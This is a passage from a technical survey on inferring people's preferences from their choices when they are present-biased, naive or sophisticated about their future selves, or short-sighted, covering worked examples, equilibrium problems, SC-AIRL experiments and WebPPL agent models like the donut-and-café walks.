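Now suppose the person can see only one of the four films, and each ticket costs the same and goes on a bill that arrives next month. The bill is the same for every film, so it drops out of the comparison. The pleasure is immediate, at 3, 5, 8 or 13 depending on the week. (O'Donoghue and Rabin give her a coupon instead of a bill, which changes nothing.)

A consistent planner waits for the best film, which is worth 13. A naive planner also intends to wait. She values later films at half their worth, so the best film is worth 6.5 to her, and she skips the first two, which are worth 3 and 5. On day 3 she takes the film worth 8, because 8 now is more than 6.5.

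The sophisticate knows she would give in on day 3. On day 2, the film she would get by waiting is worth only 4 to her, less than the 5 on offer, so she would give in then too. On day 1 she therefore chooses between 3 now and 2.5 tomorrow, and sees the worst of the four films. On day 1 she would commit herself to the third or fourth film if she could.

Foresight helps in the report example because expecting to delay again makes delaying today look worse. It hurts in the film example because expecting to give in later makes patience look pointless. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that sophistication helps more often than it hurts, but they find no general rule. In the film example, a second ticket can reverse the effect. Suppose three films are worth 6, 11 and 21. With one ticket, a sophisticate with β = ½ sees the first film. With two, she skips it because she knows that if she used a ticket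 now, she would use the other on the second film and miss the third, whereas if she waits, she has to see the last two. A naive planner with two tickets sees the first two.

The table shows the day each planner acts. The middle column is for Bushong's shorter version of the report task, which has costs of 3, 5 and 8 over three days.

| Planner | Report, four days | Report, three days | One film out of four |
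|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Resolute | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sophisticated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The learner can't tell the resolute planner from the sophisticated one using the four-day report, or the sophisticated planner from the consistent one using the three-day report. If it already knew the costs and β, it could tell all four apart by observing the same person in both. It usually knows neither, which makes the problem much harder.

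### A game with more than one solution

A modeller can compute a naive person's behaviour by finding the best plan from each day's standpoint and keeping only its first step. Sophisticated planning is harder to compute because each day's self is in effect a separate player who controls one move and must anticipate the rest. Phelps and Pollak (1968) used this structure in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, where no generation can dictate what the next one saves. The usual solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each self's choice in every situation is the best it can make, given what later selves would do.

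If there is a deadline, working backwards from it gives a single solution, apart from ties. Without one, there may be several. In Bushong's software example, a sophisticate would rather do the job tomorrow than today, but today rather than in two days' time. One equilibrium is to do it today and, if she fails to, on every second day after that. Another is to skip today and do it tomorrow or, if she fails to, on every second day after that. Her preferences don't favour either pattern. A distant deadline would leave only one, but which one is arbitrary. She does the job on day 2 if the offer expires after 1,000 days and on day 1 if it expires after 1,001.

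She could procrastinate forever even with a perfectly accurate β̂, if she switched patterns each morning and always believed she would work the next day. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by requiring that her belief about what she will do on a given date not change as the date approaches.

The problem is worse in models of saving. Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria when the horizon is infinite, even among those in which spending depends only on current wealth. They could not rule out that two identical people in the same situation would make different decisions. A learner using inverse planning might therefore attribute a difference between two savers to their values when they differ only in how they expect themselves to behave later. Maliar and Maliar (2005) also note in *Solving the Neoclassical Growth Model with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* that methods based on value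 iteration, which update V repeatedly until it settles, fail to converge in this model because it has several solutions.

Some predictions hold across many equilibria. Cao and Werning reply to Krusell and Smith in *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting* by giving conditions under which all equilibria based on current wealth give the same prediction about whether the person saves or runs down her wealth. The prediction depends on whether the interest rate exceeds a threshold set by her impatience. For problems in which the only decision is when to stop, *A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game* (2021) cites proofs that, for a class of discount functions, one equilibrium is at least as good as every other in every state. A modeller could reasonably assume that people settle on that one, though this is an extra assumption about psychology. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that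 an equilibrium exists for a broad class of agents whose discounting changes over time, but adds that it isn't always clear that they should play it.

For most preference learners, the practical approach is to impose a finite horizon and check whether the inferred values change when the horizon gets slightly longer or shorter. If they do, the data probably contain little information about values.

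### Signs that favour each model

Repeated broken plans are the clearest sign of naivety. A sophisticated planner carries out her plans unless she learns something new. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in *Present Bias* that neither exponential discounting nor sophisticated present bias can explain a person who predicts hundreds of times that she will start a diet tomorrow. Crawford (2015), *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I*, gives the example of gym members who pay more per visit on a monthly contract than they would at the door. They may likewise be overestimating how often they will go.

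A few broken plans are weak evidence of naivety. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), borrowers have consistent preferences, but their patience varies at random. They plan for each level of patience and follow through, so an impatient month may look like a broken plan even though they had allowed for it. The fully naive borrower is a limiting case of this model, someone who is certain she will be patient. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs to know what the borrower predicted as well as what she did.

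Choices alone can sometimes reveal naivety. Suppose a person must do one of three jobs, which come up one at a time and require effort now for a reward later. The first has a reward of 1 and takes no effort, the second has a reward of 8 and takes 5 units of effort, and the third has no reward and takes 1 unit of effort. With β = ½, a naive planner passes up the first job because she plans to do the second. When the second comes up, the effort puts her off, and she ends up doing the third. A consistent planner would never do this, because the first job offers more reward for less effort than the third. Neither would a sophisticate with the same β, who would take the first job.

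The corresponding sign of sophistication is choosing a worse option to avoid a temptation. Suppose a person must go to one of three successive parties. The first gives no pleasure and causes a later harm of 1. The second gives an immediate pleasure of 5 and causes a later harm of 8. The third gives a pleasure of 1 and causes no harm. The third is better than the first, but a sophisticate with β = ½ goes to the first because she knows that otherwise she would go to the second. A naive planner skips the first and then goes to the second. A learner that assumed consistency would have to treat the sophisticate's choice as an error or infer that she prefers the first party to the third.

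Planning around her own bias can also make a present-biased person look unusually diligent. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who writes a paper on Friday night, even though the paper will be worse, because she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. A time-consistent planner with the same tastes would write it on Saturday.

Paying for a commitment also suggests at least some sophistication, since fully naive people don't want one. Crawford describes an executive course in which 37 of 51 students set themselves deadlines earlier than they had to. A commitment shows that β̂ is below 1 but not that it equals β, and a partially naive person may well buy one that is too weak to hold her to her plan.

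Some apparent commitments have other explanations. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of people who keep buying snacks in small packets when large ones are better value. These buyers may be rationing themselves, or they may wrongly predict each time that they won't want many, which would suggest naivety. Savings accounts that restrict withdrawals often pay more interest, so a naive saver might choose one for the return alone.

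Naive and sophisticated planners sometimes make the same choices, and then a record of their choices can't distinguish them. Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated savers behave identically if utility is logarithmic, meaning that each 1% increase in spending adds the same amount of pleasure. In the investment problem in *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024), a sophisticated investor behaves like a naive one with a different degree of present bias, β. A learner who sees only the investor's trades could fit either model equally well, but the two models would give different estimates of her present bias.

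## Modelling people who plan only a few steps ahead

Naive and sophisticated planners predict their own future behaviour differently, but both consider the whole future when they plan. A chess player can't do that, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move.

The simplest model of someone who looks only a few moves ahead is a truncated horizon. She gives full weight to everything that happens within n steps and no weight to anything later:

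D(t) = 1 if t ≤ n, and D(t) = 0 if t > n.

At each step, a short-sighted planner finds the best plan for the next n steps, takes its first action, and plans again from wherever she ends up.

### A missed reward

Suppose n is 2 and she is at a fork. The left path leads to a reward of 1 at step 2. The right path leads to a reward of 10 at step 4, with no earlier reward. The left path looks worth 1 to her and the right path 0, so she goes left, though she would take the 10 if someone offered her a direct choice between the two rewards.

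An observer who assumes full foresight infers that she values the left-hand reward more. With softmax choice and α = 1, she goes left 73% of the time, because she is comparing 1 with 0. The observer thinks she is comparing 1 with the full value of the right-hand reward. If he knows that the left-hand reward is worth 1, he will eventually conclude that the right-hand reward is worth 0. He would reach the same figure if it were really worth 1,000, so his error can be arbitrarily large. An observer who knew her horizon would realise that her choices at this fork give no information about the value of the right-hand reward.

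### Why a low discount factor is a poor substitute

An exponential discounter would also go left if δ² × 1 > δ⁴ × 10, which holds for any δ below about 0.32. One choice therefore can't distinguish her from someone with a truncated horizon, but other choices can:

| Choice | Full foresight | Horizon of 2 steps | Exponential, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at step 2, or 10 at step 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
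| 1 at step 1, or 3 at step 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 at step 2, or 1,000 at step 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A short-sighted planner gives equal weight to all rewards within her horizon and ignores any beyond it, however large, whereas an exponential discounter gives less weight to a reward with each step of delay but will always wait for one that is large enough. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that no exponential curve can reproduce a truncated one, however it is scaled, because exponential weights are above zero at every delay and truncated weights are zero at every delay past the horizon.

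A truncated horizon can also make plans change, because the horizon moves forward with the person. If both rewards are on a single road and taking the first one ends the walk, she sets out intending to take the reward of 1 at step 2. When she gets there, the reward of 10 is two steps away and now within her horizon, so she walks past the 1 and collects the 10.

A present-biased person does the reverse, planning to wait and then giving in. In a choice between two single rewards, someone with a truncated horizon never switches from the larger, later one to the smaller, sooner one. She can prefer the later reward only if it is already within her horizon, and it stays there as it gets closer. If people reliably prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then take the $100 when it is due, a truncated horizon alone can't explain the switch.

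Like the people with noisy foresight in Gabaix and Laibson's model, she would also have no reason to pay for a commitment.

### Ignoring later rewards and ignoring later learning

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled two kinds of short-sighted planner in a 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. According to Kumar's 2016 summary, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, they used everyday scenarios and showed that a learner that assumes people plan optimally can make arbitrarily bad mistakes about short-sighted people. Evans and Stuhlmüller explain both planners more fully in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan.

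The reward-myopic agent is the truncated planner described above. It acts as if time will run out after a fixed number of steps. This saves a lot of computation, and it works when good short-term choices also lead to good long-term results. It fails at tasks like climbing a mountain, where the climb gets more exhausting until the reward at the summit. One remedy is to add artificial short-term rewards that stand in for the distant one.

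The update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but assumes that observations will stop changing its beliefs after a fixed number of steps. In fact it keeps learning, so, like a naive planner, it has a wrong model of its future self.

The two agents explore differently in bandit problems, which researchers often use to study exploration. In these problems, someone repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. A reward-myopic agent that counts only the immediate reward never tries a machine to learn about it, but it can still do well if its choices are noisy, because it then tries other machines by accident. An update-myopic agent does well even with a cutoff of one step, because a single pull of any machine is immediately informative.

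A planner who ignores what she would learn beyond a cutoff of a few steps does badly when she has to travel to get information. The book describes someone looking for dinner in a foreign city. She knows that restaurant A has a quality of 3. Further away are two neighbouring restaurants, one with a quality of 5 and the other 0. She doesn't know which is which, but she could tell by looking through the windows. If the walk takes longer than her cutoff, she plans as if she would have to choose between them blindly, for an average quality of 2.5, so she may settle for A. An observer who assumes she has full foresight might conclude that she hates walking.

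Short-sightedness of the first kind also changes what a learner should infer from a lack of exploration. In another of the book's examples, a person can choose chocolate or try an unknown option, which has a 30% chance of always giving champagne, worth 20 to her, and a 70% chance of always giving nothing. The learner is given all this and has to infer c, the value of chocolate to her. She picks chocolate on the first of N occasions.

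With full foresight, trying the unknown option is worth 0.3 × 20N if it turns out to give champagne, plus 0.7 × (N − 1)c if it doesn't and she goes back to chocolate. Sticking with chocolate is worth Nc. She should therefore stick with it only if

c > 6N/(0.3N + 0.7).

The threshold is 9.2 for two occasions and 16.2 for ten, so a learner that assumes full foresight infers a higher c from a choice of chocolate as N grows. But a person who counts only the immediate reward chooses chocolate whenever c is above 6, however many occasions are left. When Evans and his co-authors allowed for reward-myopic agents as well, the learner could attribute the same choice to a short horizon. A single choice isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it would be even harder to tell if the person's estimate of the chance of champagne were also unknown.

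### Several people who share a reward

It can help to observe a second person who wants the same things as the first but goes right at the fork instead of left. If both discount exponentially, the right-hand reward x must be greater than 1/δ² for the δ of the person who went right, and less than 1/δ² for the δ of the person who went left. Since δ is at most 1, x must be greater than 1, so the learner no longer gets the order of the rewards wrong. The size of x is still uncertain. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 put it between 1.2 and 11.1, and 0.9 and 0.8 put it between 1.2 and 1.6.

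In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study how to infer a reward function shared by several experts whose discount factors differ and are unknown. They treat these discount factors as planning horizons. Their motivating example is an intensive care unit, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others.

Each extra expert adds an equation for every combination of state and action but only one unknown for every state, so fewer combinations of reward function and discount factors fit. For every pair of discount factors that Yao and colleagues tried in a toy problem with two experts, some reward function fitted the experts' behaviour perfectly. About 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three experts, they searched discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true ones fitted, in this problem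 and two others. But this search used the exact probability of every action in every state, which no real dataset contains.

Yao and colleagues also developed two algorithms. Both try a set of discount factors, search for a reward function that explains all the experts' behaviour, and use the result to choose the next set. The first algorithm requires the experts' behaviour to be distinguishable, because an obvious extension of earlier methods can give two experts the same discount factor and fail to explain why they behave differently. In the toy problem, it ranked the three experts correctly by patience but got their discount factors wrong, at about 0, 0.35 and 1. Its reward function still transferred well to new tasks, with an average error of 0.009, compared with 0.21 for the second algorithm.

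These methods depend heavily on the assumption that everyone shares the same reward. If one doctor removes ventilators early because she worries more about the complications they cause, the methods will mistake her different values for a different discount factor. The assumption is more reasonable when one person supplies all the data, but then her horizon has to vary for some reason other than differences between people.

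### A horizon that depends on the situation

There is evidence that planning depth varies. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people planned less deeply under time pressure and stopped considering a line of action once it led to a large loss. Their method, SC-AIRL, estimates each participant's reward function and a planning depth that changes from moment to moment.

It builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains two neural networks against each other. A simulated player learns to act like the participant, and a discriminator learns to tell their actions apart. The discriminator gives each action a score of

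exp r(s, a) / [exp r(s, a) + π(a | s)],

where π(a | s) is the simulated player's probability of taking action a in state s. Training the discriminator therefore also produces an estimate of the reward, r. The standard version assumes that the participant plans over the full horizon.

SC-AIRL replaces the single simulated player with four, each with its own policy, or rule for choosing actions. All four share one reward function but add it up over different numbers of steps, h:

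r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γʰ⁻¹ r(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁), with γ = 0.99.

Rewards after that still count, because another network, called a critic, estimates the value of what comes later. "Depth" here means how many steps of reward a policy adds up before it relies on the critic's estimate. This makes SC-AIRL different from a truncated horizon, since a policy with a depth of 2 and a good critic would find the reward of 10 at step 4. If every critic were perfect, changing the depth wouldn't change how a policy's actions compare on average. In practice, the four policies behave differently because the critics learn from a limited amount of simulated play.

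Finally, a router network takes the current state and assigns a probability p(h | s) to each depth. The predicted probability of an action is the weighted average

Σₕ p(h | s) πʰ(a | s).

Kim and colleagues give the four depths equal weight while training the reward and the policies. They then freeze both and fit the router to the participant's actions. Training everything together gave worse predictions.

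Kim and colleagues tested the method on two computer games. In one, 52 participants had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads without being hit, and the planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the planning depths were equivalent to 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's on road layouts and traffic scenarios not used in training.

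| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

In the crossing game, more than half of the improvement over standard AIRL came from using a single fixed planning depth. On the highway, most of it came from mixing depths and letting the mixture change with the situation.

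Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaires. In the crossing game, participants whose depth varied less tended to report more anxiety (a correlation of −0.295), but this was no longer statistically significant after controlling for game scores. On the highway, more impulsive participants increased their depth more near a vehicle, after controlling for game scores (a correlation of 0.423). In the crossing game, the correlation between impulsivity and the change in depth near a vehicle was −0.245 and not significant.

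The opposite signs may be compatible. Participants generally planned more deeply near vehicles on the highway and less deeply when crossing roads, so more impulsive people could be making the usual adjustment more strongly in both games. But the highway measure of this adjustment was inconsistent across repeated training runs, so the result needs replication.

### Better predictions and the right reward

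The improvement in accuracy is good evidence that SC-AIRL describes these participants' behaviour better than standard AIRL does, but much weaker evidence about what they value. Behavioural cloning predicted best in both games, even though it only copies actions and learns no reward. On the highway, participants did nothing on 79.4% of the steps, so always guessing "do nothing" would have been as accurate as cloning and more accurate than SC-AIRL.

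The router can't improve the reward either, because the reward is frozen before the router is trained. In one highway run, replacing the router with equal weights lowered accuracy from 0.720 to 0.688 but left the reward function unchanged. SC-AIRL and standard AIRL also learned similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway, nearly as high as those between two runs of SC-AIRL. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a better model of how people act on a reward, rather than from a change in the reward itself.

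Agreement between the methods doesn't show that either reward is correct. Kim and colleagues also gave both methods part of the reward in advance, by adding fixed penalties for collisions during training and, in the crossing game, a bonus for getting across. They don't treat the learned reward as the participant's true one or use it to predict behaviour in a different environment.

Changing the environment can help distinguish a short planning horizon from different values. Suppose two models both predict that the person at the fork goes left 73% of the time. In one, she plans two steps ahead and the right-hand reward is worth 10 to her, while in the other she has full foresight and the reward is worth 0. Because their predictions match, more observations at the same fork will never favour either model. If the right-hand reward is moved to step 2, however, the first model predicts that she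 will almost always go right, and the second predicts that she will still go left 73% of the time.

Kim and colleagues suggest testing their depth measure by directly changing how far ahead a participant plans, for example with time pressure. If the inferred depth fell while the inferred reward stayed the same, that would be better evidence for both inferences than a further gain in accuracy.

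## Writing the agent as a program and inferring what it values

To decide whether someone is naive, sophisticated or short-sighted, a learner has to calculate how likely each kind of planner would be to make the same choices. Deriving those probabilities by hand would take new mathematics for every bias. Evans and colleagues instead modeled the person as a short computer program that makes random choices. A general inference procedure then finds which settings of the program would probably have produced the choices the learner saw.

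### Programs that make random choices

They used WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that Goodman and Stuhlmüller had introduced two years earlier. A probabilistic program can make random choices, so two runs may end differently. The programmer can set a condition and compute the distribution of results among the runs that meet it. The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* gives the example of flipping three coins. If exactly two land heads, the probability that the first coin is heads is 2/3, because it is heads in two of the three possible sequences (HHT, HTH and THH).

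WebPPL can also apply soft conditions, which make a run more or less probable without ruling it out. Its "factor" command does this by adding a number to the logarithm of the run's probability. To produce softmax choice, the program picks an action at random, computes its expected value, and uses "factor" to add α times that value, which gives the run a weight of exp(α × expected value).

This approach models the person's planning as an inference nested inside the learner's inference about her. WebPPL supports this nesting, which the tutorial chapter *social cognition* recommends for reasoning about someone who is herself reasoning.

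### Two functions that call each other

The program for a hyperbolic discounter has two functions. In simplified form:

```
choose(state, delay):
    pick an action with probability proportional to
        exp(α × value(state, action, delay))

value(state, action, delay):
    now = reward(state, action) / (1 + k × delay)
    if the episode is over, return now
    next = the state that the action leads to
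    guess = choose(next, delay + 1)     (naive)
         or choose(next, 0)             (sophisticated)
    return now + average of value(next, guess, delay + 1)
```

The two functions call each other because the person has to know what an action is worth to choose it, and its worth depends on what she will choose afterwards. The calls stop when the episode ends.

The delay counts how many steps ahead the agent is imagining, so it is 0 whenever she really acts. Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in the delay argument they use to predict their later choices. A naive planner uses delay + 1, as if her later self would still weigh the rewards from today's point of view. A sophisticated planner uses 0, because her later self will be acting at that moment. Both use delay + 1 to value the results, because the present self is deciding.

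Modeling other biases requires similarly small changes. Replacing 1/(1 + k × delay) with a weight that drops to zero after n steps gives the truncated horizon from the previous section. Evans and colleagues also allowed for false beliefs by giving the person a probability distribution over possible states, which she updates by Bayes' rule as she looks around.

### Donuts or the café

Suppose donuts give a pleasure of 10 on arrival and a harm of 10 one step later. A vegetarian café gives −10 on arrival, because she doesn't enjoy the food, and 20 one step later, because she feels much better. Before discounting, the donuts are worth 0 in total and the café 10. The short road passes the donut shop after 2 steps and reaches the café after 4. A detour avoids the shop and reaches the café after 5. Walking has a utility of 0, and k = 1.

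| Seen from | Donuts | Café, short road | Café, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 | −10/5 + 20/6 = 1.33 | −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19 |
| Donut shop door | 10 − 10/2 = 5 | −10/3 + 20/4 = 1.67 | – |

A naive planner predicts what she will do at the donut shop using her values from the start. There the café is worth 1.33 and the donuts 0.83, so she expects to walk past the shop and takes the short road. At the door the delay is 0, the donuts are worth 5 and the café 1.67, so she goes in.

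A sophisticated planner uses the values at the door to predict that she will choose donuts if she takes the short road. The short road is therefore worth 0.83 to her and the detour 1.19, so she takes the detour.

Evans and colleagues' map also has a second, identical donut shop slightly closer to the start. Their naive agent, Alice, passes the closer shop on her way to the café and then eats at the other one. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have stopped at the closer shop. Her route is therefore evidence that she abandoned a plan, which a record of where she ate would not show. Their sophisticated agent, Beth, takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go straight to the closer donut shop, unless she valued the café so much that she could trust herself to resist the donuts.

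### Inferring her preference from three evenings

Now suppose the learner doesn't know what she prefers. On the first evening she takes the detour to the café. On the next two evenings, roadworks close the detour, and she walks up the short road and eats donuts. This is a small version of the three-meal example from Evans and colleagues, who reported a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

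The learner considers two sets of preferences she might have. In one, she prefers the café, with the rewards given above. In the other, she prefers donuts, which give 10 on arrival and do no harm later, while the café gives −10 and then only 10. She may be consistent (k = 0), naive or sophisticated (both with k = 1), and her choices may be reliable (α = 5) or erratic (α = 0.1). That makes twelve possible people, and the learner starts by giving each the same probability.

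The probability of all three evenings is the probability that she takes the detour, multiplied by the square of the probability that she enters the donut shop once at its door. For the reliable, naive café-lover, softmax noise applies to her predictions too, so she predicts a 0.92 probability that she will walk past the donuts, and the short road is worth 1.30 to her on average. The detour is worth 1.19, so she takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(5 × 0.105)) = 0.37. At the door she almost always goes in, so the probability of all three evenings is also about 0.37.

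| Prefers, planner | Detour (α = 5) | Donuts at door | All three | Detour (α = 0.1) | Donuts at door | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café, consistent | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.041 |
| Café, naive | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.372 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.171 |
| Café, sophisticated | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.856 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.171 |
| Donuts, consistent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.174 |
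| Donuts, naive | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.250 |
| Donuts, sophisticated | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.242 |

Because the twelve started out equally probable, each one's posterior probability is its share of the total. The café-lovers add up to 1.611 and the donut-lovers to 0.666, so the probability that she prefers the café is 1.611/2.277, or 0.71, although she ate there only once. The reliable, sophisticated café-lover alone accounts for 0.38.

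A learner that considered only consistent planners would have just two non-negligible numbers to compare, 0.041 and 0.174. It would infer with probability 0.81 that she prefers donuts, and with certainty that she is erratic, since no reliable, consistent person would behave like this.

The answer depends heavily on how much noise the learner expects. Starting with a probability of three-quarters that she is erratic would lower the café's 0.71 to 0.54, and starting with one-tenth would raise it to 0.94. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their own example, where the probability rose above 0.59 as they lowered the starting probability of high noise.

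The same α also doesn't make all agents equally reliable. Seen from the start, hyperbolic discounting shrinks the gap between the café and the donuts from 10 to 0.5. With α = 5, a consistent agent who prefers the café practically never ends up with donuts, while a sophisticated discounter with the same preference fails to take the detour 14% of the time. A learner that fixes α in advance therefore also makes an assumption about how noisy discounters are.

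### How human judges explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues drew the walks themselves, so they had no real person's preferences to compare with the model's answers. They used human judgement as the standard, assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar settings.

Evans and colleagues showed the three-meal example to 50 people, of whom 27 (54%) inferred that the agent preferred the café. They give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14. An even split lies within either margin, so the result is poor evidence that most people infer a preference for the café. It is better evidence that many people don't just count visits, because if everyone did, nearly all of them would have chosen donuts. The match with 0.59 also means less than it seems to, because the share of people who favour an answer is a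 different quantity from how sure one judge is of it.

Two other studies asked people to explain the walks. In one, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, then either Alice's walk or Beth's. They scored four explanations from 1 to 3, including a wish for variety and a liking for long walks. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice, and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth.

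In the other study, people saw no earlier walks and didn't know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. The map of Beth's walk now showed a closed noodle shop. People no longer favoured temptation as the explanation. They more often suggested that Alice hadn't known about the closer donut shop or liked the other one better, or that Beth had set out for noodles and found the shop closed.

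The model also ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. Its top three explanations of each walk matched people's, but there were only four to rank, so this shows little more than agreement on the worst. The contrast between the two studies is more informative because it shows that people attribute a walk to temptation when they already have reason to think the agent prefers the café. A learner with only one walk to go on should be equally cautious about inferring temptation.

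These studies are reasonable evidence that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do. They can't show that either is right, because a mistake shared by the model and the people would count as a success. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* is limited in the same way as evidence for the method. In its experiments, a model of this general kind predicted people's inferences, and people didn't expect others to maximise utility perfectly. But people can use a sensible method and still misjudge a stranger's preferences.

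Evans and colleagues said that finding an alternative to human judgement was a priority. One could ask real diners a week ahead where they want to eat, hide the answers from the learner, and test whether it can infer them from the diners' routes.

### Priors that look neutral

Evans and colleagues gave each unknown quantity a uniform prior over a limited range. They added a variable for whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. Without this variable, a uniform prior over a continuous range of the discount rate k would assign zero probability to her being exactly time-consistent.

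A uniform prior can still favour some explanations over others. Let x be the later benefit of the café, which was 20 above. A naive planner sets out for the café only if −2 + x/6 is more than 0.83, so x must be above 17. She gives in at the donut shop only if −10/3 + x/4 is less than 5, so x must be below 33.3. If the learner's prior for x runs from 0 to 40, 41% of it falls in this range. If it runs from 0 to 400, only 4% does. Widening the prior alone makes the temptation explanation ten times less probable.

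The claim that Alice likes one donut shop better than the other is much less affected, because it requires only that one number be larger than another. Evans and colleagues give essentially this reason for why the model ranked time inconsistency low in the second explanation study. A learner should therefore repeat its inference with several ranges before it reports that someone gave in to temptation. Evidence from other people would help more. For example, if most customers rate the café's later benefit between 10 and 30, the learner has no reason to consider a value of 400.

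### The cost of trying every possibility

For the 2016 results, Evans and colleagues divided each range into a grid and calculated the exact probability of every combination. This method is practical only for small problems.

Planning takes a lot of computation even without discounting. The online book describes an agent on a line who can step left, step right or stay put. Over ten steps, that gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of actions, but only 121 combinations of place and time. If the program stores each result the first time it computes it, a technique called memoization, the work grows with the number of combinations rather than the number of sequences. Discounting makes memoization less effective because the café is worth a different amount from four steps away than from two, so the program has to store a separate value for each delay.

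The learner then has to repeat the planning for every candidate person. Six unknown quantities with ten possible values each give a million candidates. If the candidates might also be wrong about which shops are open, each one's plan has to cover everything that person could learn on the way, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

Instead of checking every point on a grid of possible values, the learner can draw samples. The tutorial *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* estimates how noisy a diner's choices are by drawing 5,000 samples with a Markov chain, a random walk that spends most of its time among the more probable values. The learner still has to solve a planning problem for each new value it tries, so sampling helps most when there are many unknowns and the planning is easy.

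Another option is to find a formula for what the person will do. *A Continuous-Time Tractable Model for Present-Biased Agents* (Akagi et al., 2025) derives one for a model that allows several discount functions, including the hyperbola. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2025) extends a formula for beta-delta planners that previously worked only when δ = 1 to other values of δ. Both papers predict behaviour from known preferences. A learner could use such formulas to calculate its likelihoods without simulating the person, but only for the tasks they cover.

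Other researchers have changed what the programmer has to specify. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas replace the usual noise with a limit on how long each person computes, and infer that limit along with the person's goals. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) ask whether a learner could infer people's biases from data instead of relying on a programmer to specify them.

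Researchers have also continued to apply inverse planning to biases other than discounting. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives a practical reason to model people accurately: artificial agents that learn only by playing with copies of themselves cooperate poorly with humans.

### Learning the discount function when the rewards are known

The learner in the donut example had to infer both the rewards and the type of planner. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, assume that the rewards are known and infer only the discount function. This suits an experiment in which the researcher sets the payoffs. They also treat time as continuous, so discrete time steps won't work.

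They start from Sozou's idea that people discount because a reward may disappear at an unknown rate. A more flexible belief about that rate, known as a gamma distribution, gives the curve

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ.

With a = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola with k = 1/b. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the ordinary hyperbola fails for rewards that never end. A constant reward of 1 over a period T is worth ln(1 + kT)/k, which grows without limit as T increases, so every plan with an endless supply of good things has infinite value and the person can't rank them. If a is above 1 and the rewards have an upper limit, the total value stays finite.

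The value V of being in state x at time t must satisfy

h(t) V(x, t) = max over actions of [reward + expected rate of change of V],

where h(t) = a/(b + t) is the risk of loss that the person expects at time t. Schultheis and colleagues train a neural network to approximate V. They sample random states and times and adjust the network to shrink the gap between the two sides of the equation, which spares them from listing every state.

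The method infers a and b from the moments when a person switches from one action to another. If she always takes the better action, the two must be equally good to her at the moment she switches. The method therefore looks for the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared differences in value between the two actions at these moments. A second network estimates how V changes with a and b, and the learner uses this estimate to choose which direction to adjust them.

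They tested this on two simulated problems. In one, a person either spends her income at once or invests it for later interest. In the other, she moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a large one further away. After adding random errors to the switching times, they calculated the mismatch for a range of values of a and b. The mismatch was low near the true values, and the adjustments mostly pointed towards them. The results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but the tests included no human data. The method requires the researcher to know how the environment works and exactly when the person switched.

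More importantly, the simulated people are consistent, unlike Alice. Schultheis and colleagues weight a reward at time τ, as seen from time t, by S(τ)/S(t), so the curve starts when the task begins and doesn't restart as the person moves. With this weighting and a = b = 1 in the donut example, after two steps the donuts are worth 10 − 10 × 3/4 = 2.5 and the café is worth −10 × 3/5 + 20 × 3/6 = 4. Alice therefore walks past the donut shop, as she planned.

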